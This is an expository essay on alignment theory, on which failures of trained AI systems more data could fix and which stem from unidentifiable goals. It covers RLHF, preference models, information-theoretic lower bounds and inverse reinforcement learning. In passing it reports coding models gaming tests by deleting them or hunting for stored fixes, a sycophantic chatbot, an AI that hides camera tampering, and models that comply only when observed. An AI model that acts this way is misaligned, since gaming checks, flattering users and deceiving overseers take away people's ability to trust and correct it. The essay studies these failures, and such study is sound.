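# Which Alignment Failures More Data Could Fix and Which No Algorithm Can Avoid

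## Four alignment failures and how models are trained

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want it to do. Current systems learn their behaviour from data, so they can fail either because the data never contained the information they needed or because training made bad use of data that did. One example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still played skilfully, but it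 generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A million more training levels would not have helped if the coin lay at the end of every one. On such levels, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" require the same moves and earn the same reward, so no number of them can show which goal the designers meant. Networks went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed one. Those levels are distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy goal lead to different behaviour. The kind of data, meaning the procedure that produces it, had to change, while the amount hardly mattered.

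### From raw text to an assistant

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in a longer sequence of steps, and information about what people want can be lost at each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard sequence, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it an assistant. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006 supplies the name, then continues with scraps of web text about governors, gambling law and calendars. Developers therefore train the model further on questions paired with good answers, about 10,000 pairs for InstructGPT,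 until it reliably answers what it is asked.

Good answers take a lot of work to write, and people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one, so the next step is to collect comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the one they prefer. Raters for an early Anthropic model marked how strongly they favoured one answer over the other on an eight-point scale, but training kept only which answer won. The winning answer may still be wrong, since the rater only compared it with the alternative on the screen.

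What developers would like to optimize is the true reward, the score that measures what people actually want. Training never sees it in full. The comparisons serve to train a stand-in, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

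P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model puts the chosen answer two points ahead, the penalty is 0.13, and if it puts that answer two points behind, the penalty is 2.13. Adding five to every reward changes no probability, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences. It assumes that people choose this way, and the comparisons do not guarantee that they do.

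The last step optimizes the language model against the reward model. The number that the reward model returns now acts as a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for the true one. The model as it was before this step is the base policy, "policy" being the usual word for whatever maps situations to actions, or here prompts to answers. Pushing the proxy reward as high as it will go tends to end badly, because the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those that raters compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and maximize

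average proxy reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, we sample answers from the new policy and average the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. A KL budget caps how far optimization may move the model by this measure, and a larger β keeps the model within a smaller budget.

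This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the base policy gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a warm one 10%, and the reward model scores the warm one two points higher. The best policy then gives the warm answer 45% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 0.25. Even a good answer needs a very high score to become common if the base policy would almost never give it.

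Best-of-N has a similar effect without further training. The developer samples N answers from the model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The answers users see move further from the base policy as N grows.

Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with automatically checked tasks. A program scores each answer, for instance by running tests on code, and training makes the passing answers more likely. The program replaces the reward model, but its score is still a proxy reward, because code can pass the tests without doing what the task requires.

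Few developers now run these steps only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production training as a continuing process in which developers repeatedly update the preference data and reward models. This affects what data can fix, because a new round of comparisons can cover the answers the current model gives, changing the kinds of answers in the data as well as adding more comparisons.

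### The failures

The four failures are reward hacking, goal misgeneralization, sycophancy and a model's failure to report what it knows. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task, as when a coding model deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. Gui gave leading coding models hard repair tasks in a sealed environment, and nearly every model searched for the finished fix in the project's stored history or elsewhere on the disk. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward and exploiting visible tests, and that researchers should not combine them into one rate.

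Reward hacking can reach a stage called overoptimization, where further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. For example, a chatbot's answers might grow longer and more confident, and keep scoring higher after users have begun to find them worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has improved at the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what people want. Lambert also considers models robust to overoptimization when a program checks their answers. That claim is hard to reconcile with Gui's results unless it is limited to checks that a model can't pass more easily than by doing the task. Gui thinks the models picked up their habit in training environments that leaked the answer.

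Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them for a goal that nobody intended, as happened in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any kind of learning. Its definition requires only that the model could achieve the intended goal and that its behaviour fits a different one. The model does not have to represent a goal internally or want anything. Reward hacking can look similar from outside, but a model that hacks its reward scores high on the training reward, whereas the CoinRun network scored low once the coin had moved.

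Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, a user told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it called this "incredibly powerful".

Eliciting latent knowledge is the task of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, and the failure is a false or missing report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI must somehow account for the tampering to predict the footage. Yet when its owners ask whether the diamond is safe, it may answer yes, because a person watching the screen would think so.

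### Missing information and poor use of information

Information is missing when the data would look the same, or nearly the same, whichever of two goals were the right one. The original CoinRun levels are one example. The diamond is another, if people train the AI only on questions they can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model that reports the facts and a model that reports what a human would believe can give identical answers throughout such training.

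A learner may still get such a case right. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere, and that inductive bias determines which of them a model learns. Inductive bias means the leanings that come from the model's architecture, the training algorithm and similar design choices. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report that a different algorithm solved the CoinRun problem with no new reward information from the changed levels. But if the designers had wanted the character to run right, a preference for the coin would have been a mistake, and the rewards in the original levels could not have revealed it.

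In cases of poor use of information, the data distinguish the right behaviour from the wrong one, but the training method does not act on the difference. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe one way this can happen. Take two solutions that a network might learn: a simple one that fits the data slightly worse, and a complex one, the intended one, that fits slightly better. In Bayesian learning, where each solution gets a probability given the data, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution after n examples is roughly

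(gap in complexity) × log n − (gap in fit) × n

The second term eventually outweighs the first because n grows faster than its logarithm, so more data of the same kind fixes this failure. With a complexity gap of 10 and a fit gap of 0.01 per example, the simple but wrong solution is preferred until about 9,100 examples.

In the original CoinRun levels, both goals explain the rewards equally well, so the gap in fit is zero. Only the first term remains, and it grows with n. If running right is the simpler solution, a million more levels would make this learner favor it more strongly. More data can therefore repair one failure and entrench another, at least in Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that the same mathematics extends to the way developers actually train networks.

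When the procedure that produces the data leaves out needed information, collecting more data the same way doesn't help, and a better algorithm helps only if its inductive biases happen to match what people want. The remedy is to change the procedure, by moving the coin or letting raters see what they had been missing, or to defend an assumption that fills the gap. When the procedure provides enough information but training uses it poorly, the remedy is to improve the algorithm, adjust the limits on optimization, or collect more examples. Telling the two cases apart takes formal tests, since the faulty behaviour can look the same in both.

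The same kind of failure can come from missing information or from poor use of the information available. In CoinRun, when the coin is always at the end, the information is missing. When 2% of coins are moved, the data favour the coin, but Langosco and colleagues found that moving more of them helped further, so some of the failures that remained at 2% came from poor use of information already in the data. Sycophancy can also have either cause. Raters who cannot spot an error may choose the flattering answer, and their comparisons then look the same as they would if flattery were the goal. Other raters may catch the error and choose the correction, but a reward model with too few such comparisons may still miss the pattern. Lambert calls it an open question which training errors produced the flattery, hedging and constant apologies of early chat models. Lambert's candidates include reward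 models that cannot fit people's preferences or that overfit the comparisons, both of which are poor use of information. Lambert also asks how well paid raters' judgements represent what users want, and where the two differ, the information was never in the data.

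## How to tell missing information from poor use of it

The first step in telling missing information from poor use of it is to check whether the goal is identifiable. A goal is identifiable from a given kind of data if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of that kind would determine it. If two goals would produce exactly the same data, neither is identifiable from that data.

Data that leave the true reward ambiguous can still be good enough for a particular application. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function that turns the true reward into data, and an application as a function that turns a reward into a result, such as the best policy. The data are good enough for the application if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result.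 By this test, the constant that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave undetermined is harmless, because adding it to every reward doesn't change which answer is best. The ambiguity in CoinRun was harmful, because the two goals called for different moves once the coin was placed elsewhere.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are indistinguishable at one step, they are also indistinguishable in everything computed from that step alone. For example, no model trained only on which answer won can recover how strongly the early Anthropic model's raters preferred that answer in a particular pair.

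### The two-worlds argument

Harmful ambiguity defeats every algorithm, and the proof is short. Take the original CoinRun levels as the data.

1. Imagine two worlds. In one the designers want the character to reach the coin, and in the other they want it to run right. Both worlds produce the same training data with the same probabilities.
2. An algorithm's only inputs are the data and perhaps some random numbers. It therefore has the same chance of producing any given policy in both worlds.
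3. Now put the coin somewhere new, so that no policy is acceptable in both worlds. If the algorithm produces a coin-seeking policy with probability p, it fails with probability at least 1 − p in the world where the coin matters, and at least p in the other.
4. The two failure probabilities add up to at least one, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

The argument holds for any network size, training method or number of levels, so it covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. But it needs the assumption in step 3. If the system could stop and ask, and the designers would accept a question in either world, one policy would suit both worlds and the argument would fail.

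### When the data differ slightly

Two goals seldom produce exactly the same data. Let d be the KL divergence between the distribution of a single sample under one goal and its distribution under the other. Le Cam's two-point method uses d to calculate the minimum amount of data needed to tell the goals apart. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) summarizes the method as finding two well-separated possibilities whose data are nearly indistinguishable.

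Divergence adds up over independent samples, so n of them have a total divergence of nd. A result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how differently anything can behave in the two worlds: for any event, twice the squared difference between its two probabilities is at most the total divergence. Take the event that the algorithm picks the first goal. If its error rate is at most a in each world, this event has probability at least 1 − a in one world and at most a in the other, a difference of at least 1 − 2a. Therefore 2(1 − 2a)² ≤ nd, or

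n ≥ 2(1 − 2a)² / d

Suppose a coin lands heads either 49% or 51% of the time, and we want to say which with at most a 5% chance of error. Here d is about 0.0008 and a is 0.05, so the formula gives a minimum of 2 × 0.81 / 0.0008, or about 2,000 flips. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook that proves a version of this bound, notes that the proof covers all decision rules at once. Checking whether heads or tails came up more often needs about 6,800 flips, so the bound is too low by a factor of about three. But it grows at the right rate as the gap shrinks. For a coin that lands heads 49.9% or 50.1% of the time, a gap one-tenth as large, both figures are about a hundred times higher.

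Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater choosing between two answers whose rewards differ by 0.04 picks the higher-reward answer about 51% of the time, just as the 51% coin lands heads. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same inequality for preference labels and adds that d falls to zero if raters never notice the difference. In that case, no number of labels can bring the worst-case error below one half.

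Usually there are more than two candidate goals. Fano's inequality covers the general case, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain how to use it. Suppose the right goal is equally likely to be any of M candidates, and the divergence per sample between any two of them is at most d. Then every algorithm satisfies

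probability of error ≥ 1 − (nd + log 2) / log M

The term log M is the initial uncertainty, and nd is the most that n samples can remove. If the samples supply only half the information needed to identify the goal, the algorithm will be wrong about half the time or more, ignoring the small correction log 2. With about a million candidates and samples as weak as the coin flips above, reaching a 5% error rate takes at least 15,600 samples. The inequality gives no useful bound when M is 2, so the two-world formula is still useful in that case.

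Often a guess only needs to be close to the true goal. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the bound that counts such guesses as correct, replacing M with M divided by the largest number of candidates that any one guess can be close enough to. If each guess is close enough to about a thousand of the million goals, the minimum drops to roughly 7,400 samples.

### Four diagnoses

When a trained system fails, there are four possible explanations, and each needs different evidence.

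| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little data of the right kind | The error keeps falling as data grow, and is close to the lower bound for that amount | More of the same data |
| The wrong kind of data | A proof that two goals produce the same data but call for different actions | A new procedure for producing data, or an assumption that fills the gap |
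| An algorithm that wastes the data | Another algorithm does better on the same data, whichever goal produced them | The better algorithm |
| Information present but too costly to extract | Unlimited computing would recover the goal, but every fast method fails | More computing, or help that makes the search cheaper |

A simplified CoinRun shows the difference between too little data and the wrong kind. Suppose 2% of levels have a moved coin, and the reward on one such level is enough to show which goal is right. The chance that none of n levels has a moved coin is 0.98 to the power n, and in that case the two-worlds argument applies. Any algorithm then needs at least 114 levels to keep its worst-case error to 5%. If only one level in 10,000 has a moved coin, it needs about 23,000. More levels would solve the problem in both cases, but they wouldn't help if the coin never moved.

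Before blaming a failure on too little data, one should also show that the algorithm already extracts most of the information in the data. Scarlett and Cevher describe lower bounds as certificates of this. If a method's guaranteed error matches the lower bound, no other method can do much better in the worst case. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an upper and a lower bound on the error of a policy learned from comparisons. The two bounds match up to a constant factor, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

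Even unlimited, noiseless data can be the wrong kind. Suppose a model can't tell three questions apart and must answer all of them in the same style. Raters prefer style A by one point on each of two questions, and style B on the third. They make the same choices whether B's lead is one point or ten, but A is the better style overall in the first case and B in the second. Numerical scores would show which is better. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general result of this type that holds even when the algorithm can request unlimited, noiseless comparisons as it learns. For any pretrained model and any algorithm, there is a true reward for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of abilities the model can choose among. They assume that post-training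 only teaches the model which of its existing abilities to use, and that there are far more questions than the model can tell apart.

Sometimes a new procedure can't supply the missing information either. *Norms at a Price* (2026) contrasts ordinary goal misgeneralization, which more varied training can fix, with the problem of telling a model that always complies from one that complies only when observed. Only data from unobserved behaviour would distinguish the two, but any interaction that developers log and score counts as observed. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if a model adapts to the test, more tests of the same sort do not resolve the ambiguity.

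An algorithm that uses its data poorly can fail as persistently as one that lacks information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* constructs a problem with four actions where the usual method fails this way. That method fits the most likely reward and then takes the action that scores highest, and it falls at least 0.1 short of the best expected reward for every sample size above one. A pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of actions whose rewards are uncertain, succeeds on the same data.

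A method can also waste data by reducing its error too slowly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares training a reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose the reward depends on only ten of 10,000 possible features. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than 10,000/n, while the error of a reward model restricted to a few features falls to about 92/n, leaving out constants and smaller factors. DPO would therefore need roughly a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy. The reward model has this advantage only if it is known in advance that few features matter.

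Looking inside a model can show where it fails to use information it has. Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as recognizing a waterbird by the water behind it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a simple logistic regression could recover the correct feature from the internal representations of such classifiers, including some that scored 0% on images where the shortcut was misleading. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that training methods designed to resist shortcuts beat standard training by a wide margin, but that the gap nearly vanished once researchers retrained just the last layer of each network. The networks with standard training had learned the useful features but given them too little weight.

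This evidence is easy to overinterpret because the retraining used a different kind of data, a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer worked. A network can contain a feature even if its training data didn't show that people wanted it to use that feature. But the feature was easy to decode, so a lack of computing power was not the obstacle. It is the obstacle for some encrypted messages. Such a message may have only one sensible reading, which trying every key would reveal, but nobody can do that much computation.

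### Why a flat curve is not enough

Researchers often plot a system's error against the amount of training data, but a flat curve can mean either that the data lack the needed information or that the algorithm uses it poorly. In the four-action problem, the error never drops below 0.1 with the usual method, and the algorithm is the cause. A network that runs to the right in the original CoinRun levels also keeps failing however many levels it trains on, but it fails because those levels lack the information it needs.

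A curve can look flat even when the only problem is a shortage of data. With the coin that lands heads 49.9% or 50.1% of the time, going by the majority is wrong about 49% of the time after 100 flips, 47% after 1,000, and 2% after a million. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 flips would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

Trying another algorithm on the same data helps tell missing information from poor use of it. Success shows that the data was sufficient only if the algorithm would succeed whichever goal was right. Armstrong and colleagues' solution to CoinRun doesn't meet this condition, so it doesn't show that the original levels identified the goal. The pessimistic method does meet it, because its guarantee holds for every reward that fits the stated assumptions.

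Failing to find a better algorithm is weak evidence that information is missing, since a better one may exist that nobody has tried. A more useful experiment is to change the kind of data while keeping the amount fixed. If the error drops sharply, missing information becomes the more likely explanation, though the new data might just be easier for a poor algorithm to use. Only a proof that the two worlds produce the same data shows that no algorithm could tell them apart.

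### What lower bounds leave open

Such a proof is still about the worst case. A lower bound means that every algorithm fails on some problem, but the problem a developer faces may be an easier one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the example of a gambler who always plays the first slot machine, which is a foolish strategy but works perfectly whenever that machine is the best.

Bounds also hold only for the kind of data they assume. Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers only comparisons, so it no longer applies once raters also give reliable numerical scores.

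When the data fit two goals equally well, prior assumptions can still favor one. Suppose nine out of ten designers who put a coin in a game want players to reach it. An algorithm that always goes for the coin will then be wrong for only 10% of designers, though it will be wrong every time for them. If the assumption is mistaken, the original levels can't correct it, because they are equally likely under both goals. Odds of nine to one before training are still nine to one after a million levels. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies learners that train on some proxies for what people want and must then do well on others. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the observed proxies relate to the unobserved ones.

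Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers sets of possible rewards so varied that there are arbitrarily long lists of answer pairs on which any combination of people's preferences is possible. Learning the preference on one pair then gives no information about the others, and any finite sample misses most of the pairs on a long enough list. No algorithm can therefore learn to choose well from any finite amount of data. This result does not apply if the preferences follow a simpler pattern.

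Theorems about how much computation a problem requires have similar limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about any general procedure for certifying that a system is aligned, but it accepts that the hardness results it relies on do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

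## What people's choices cannot reveal about what they want

Developers can also try to learn what people want by watching what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with behaviour, usually a skilled person's, and searches for a reward that would explain it. A robot given the true reward could act well in situations nobody had demonstrated. But behaviour alone doesn't identify that reward, even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

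Someone who moves from A to B might like B or dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell studied this problem in 2000 for finitely many situations and a reward that depends only on which one the person is in. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell worked out which rewards fit a given optimal behaviour and found that more than one does. A constant reward always fits, for example, because it makes every action optimal. Their method picks the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but the behaviour itself doesn't support that reward over the others that fit.

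### Potential shaping

Many of the rewards that fit differ only by potential shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Let γ be the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Now assign any number Φ(s), a "potential", to each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over time, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. For example, if the first step leads to state s₁, it adds γΦ(s₁). The second step subtracts Φ(s₁), which discounting multiplies by γ, so the two terms cancel. Every plan from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and coauthors with proving in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

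Suppose a person lives in one of two towns, A or B, and each day can stay or move. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and a ticket from A to B costs five points. We see her move from A to B and stay there. One explanation is that she earns a point for each day that ends in B. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 gives another explanation, in which she enjoys arriving in B, hates leaving it, and gets nothing from living there.

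| Step | Enjoys living in B | Enjoys arriving in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | −4 | 5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 |

Under the first reward, moving to B and staying there is worth −4 plus 0.9 × 10, which is 5. Under the second, it is worth 5 immediately and nothing afterwards. Both totals are more than the zero she would get by staying in A. Setting Φ to 10 in both towns instead subtracts one point from every step, so the reward then describes someone who dislikes A rather than someone who likes B.

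### When the ambiguity does harm

If a system only has to act for her in these two towns, with the same discount rate, either reward will lead it to the right actions, so the ambiguity is harmless by the test in the previous section. That can change if the discount rate does. At γ = 0.5, living in B forever is worth only two points, so a five-point ticket is no longer worth buying under the first reward, though it still is under the second, because the ten points come on arrival.

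A change in the consequences of actions can do more damage. Suppose someone chooses a sure three points over a gamble. The gamble might pay four points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or it might pay two points either way. At even odds it is worth two points in both cases, so no number of such choices can show which case is true. If the chance of success rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 3.6 points in the first case and still two in the second, so the person should now take it only in the first case. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, for any change of environment and any values one picks for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward gives those actions those values and still fits the original behaviour exactly. The theorem applies when rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

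They also work out what other kinds of data cannot determine. The table assumes unlimited data, a fixed environment and people who choose in the way stated.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour of someone who errs at random, and less often when errors are costly | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes |
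| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |

If people make fewer errors when they have a stronger preference between two options, the frequency of their errors shows how strong the preference is. The choices of someone who never erred would reveal only how they rank the options, which isn't enough to tell whether they would prefer a sure second-best to a coin flip between the best and the worst. So error-free comparisons may not be enough to identify the best action, even in the environment where people made them, if that environment involves chance.

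Cao and colleagues measure the ambiguity for a person who errs at random in this way. With n states and k actions, there are nk average rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The person's choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state free. In the two towns, there are four rewards to find and two free numbers. The free numbers can take any value, because whatever long-run values we assign to the states, exactly one set of average rewards would produce the observed behaviour.

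Economists have studied the same problem for decades as "dynamic discrete choice", for instance to infer what workers value from the jobs they take. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard economic model and the standard machine-learning model are the same. One solution, from the economists Magnac and Thesmar, is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. This supplies the missing number for each state, but the observed behaviour can't confirm the assumption.

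### A second environment, or another kind of feedback

Data can also supply the missing numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two people who share the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their discount rates differ, or if their actions have sufficiently different consequences. In the two-town example, any two different discount rates are enough. If a patient person buys the ticket and an impatient one doesn't, arriving in B can't be what they enjoy. The observer has to know both discount rates and exactly how often each person makes each choice, and has to be right that the two people want the same thing. When their environments are nearly alike, small errors in those frequencies cause large errors in the inferred reward, so inferring it accurately takes a great deal of data.

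The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it there is. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measured how much each type of feedback narrowed the set of possible weights. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it the most, because a demonstration shows that each action taken was at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison rules out only the weights that would reverse one preference. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it the most, because they can rank every course of action against every other, including bad ones that no expert would demonstrate.

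Even unlimited feedback in one environment left some ambiguity about what people want. Larian and colleagues designed a method that picks environments that complement one another, then picks the feedback to collect in each. With the same amount of feedback, the rewards it learned led to better decisions in new environments than rewards learned from evenly spread feedback. But the comparison assumed that people choose without error, so it shows only what feedback can achieve once the observer knows how people's choices relate to what they want.

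### Goals and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the observer knows how well people pursue their goals. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

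Any reward at all is then possible, because some planner will turn it into the observed behaviour. Consider four explanations of the woman who moves to town B:

- She wants to live in B and plans well.
- She wants to stay out of B, but always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- She wants nothing in particular and acts out of habit.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she does perform, and thinks only one step ahead.

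The second explanation is the most dangerous, since an assistant that accepted it would try to keep her out of the town she loves. Watching her in more environments may not help. Someone who perfectly maximises R and someone who perfectly minimises −R act the same way everywhere, so the two-worlds argument applies to any amount of behaviour in any number of settings. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on an earlier theorem that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward for which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have under any reward.

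The last three explanations look contrived, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether a preference for simple explanations would eliminate them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and argue as follows.

1. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the behaviour with a few extra lines that run one on the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
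2. The "habit" explanation is just a description of the behaviour plus a few lines, and so is the one in which she wants whatever she does. Both are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Changing a good planner for R into a backwards planner for −R takes little more than two minus signs. The length stays nearly the same, so simplicity barely separates what she wants from its exact opposite.

The argument only works in a programming language where basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones. They point out that a sensible explanation of human behaviour must include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate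 than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, so behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is the sensible one. The conjecture is plausible, but we can see the danger in the third step without it.

The third step has a gap, however, because explanations of nearly the same length could still have very different probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the true explanation is the shorter one, and a different programming language could reverse the order. The prior might therefore strongly favor a goal over its opposite for reasons unrelated to the person.

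### What assumptions about mistakes restore

Fairly weak assumptions remove much of this ambiguity. Suppose people pick the better of two options more than half the time, and split evenly between options they value equally. Then someone who usually picks X over Y must prefer X. This rules out backwards planning and pure habit. It also lets us work out how the person ranks the options, but not how much more they value one than another. If we also assume that the woman cares about where she lives and not about which actions she performs, we can rule out the fourth explanation too.

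Armstrong and Mindermann accept this way out. They note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and failings and often agree, which would be impossible without some shared assumptions not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set. They and their critics can therefore agree that modest assumptions restore a good deal of information, so their dispute is smaller than it first appears. But as in CoinRun, the data still can't correct a wrong assumption that fits them as well as the right one does.

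Systematic mistakes make it especially hard to infer what people want from what they choose. Suppose a man orders takeaway on nine nights out of ten and cooks on the other. If his errors are random in the Bradley–Terry sense, he values takeaway about 2.2 points more than cooking, because 2.2 is the natural logarithm of nine-to-one odds. But if we know that evening tiredness adds three points to the appeal of the easier option, his considered preference is for cooking, by 0.8 points. If tiredness adds only one point, he prefers takeaway by 1.2. His orders are consistent with any split of the 2.2 points between preference and tiredness. The same arithmetic would apply to raters with a known tendency to favour answers that agree with them.

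Orders he places in the morning could show what he wants, if we assume that tiredness doesn't affect him then. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which researchers inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and found that treating systematic errors as random sometimes gave the wrong answer. Knowledge about a person's biases therefore helps us infer what he wants, but it has to come from a source other than the choices we are interpreting.

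Inexperience causes another known pattern of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer trying out genres. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys each one. The results depend on how the viewer learns.

In one model, the observer knows only that the viewer's average shortfall per choice eventually vanishes. The observer can do well by guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. Over any number of rounds, the observer's total shortfall is at most one point more than the limit on the viewer's. But no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes each genre. A viewer who likes thrillers best will settle on them whether comedies are almost as good or far worse, so the observer's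 average error in estimating those preferences may never shrink.

In the other model, the viewer's estimates become accurate but the choices stay random, with better genres chosen more often according to a known formula. The observer can then learn the rewards themselves, provided the observer knows how random the choices are and fixes the constant that choices leave undetermined. If the viewer eventually chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the gap between their rewards is one point on the Bradley–Terry scale used earlier. More data are useful in both models, but the observer can learn the size of a preference only in this one.

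### Comparisons from people who disagree

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people, each of whom may contribute very few. Pooling hides information even if everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss. In its model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers with probabilities that depend on β times the difference in utility. The larger β is, the more often users choose the answer they prefer.

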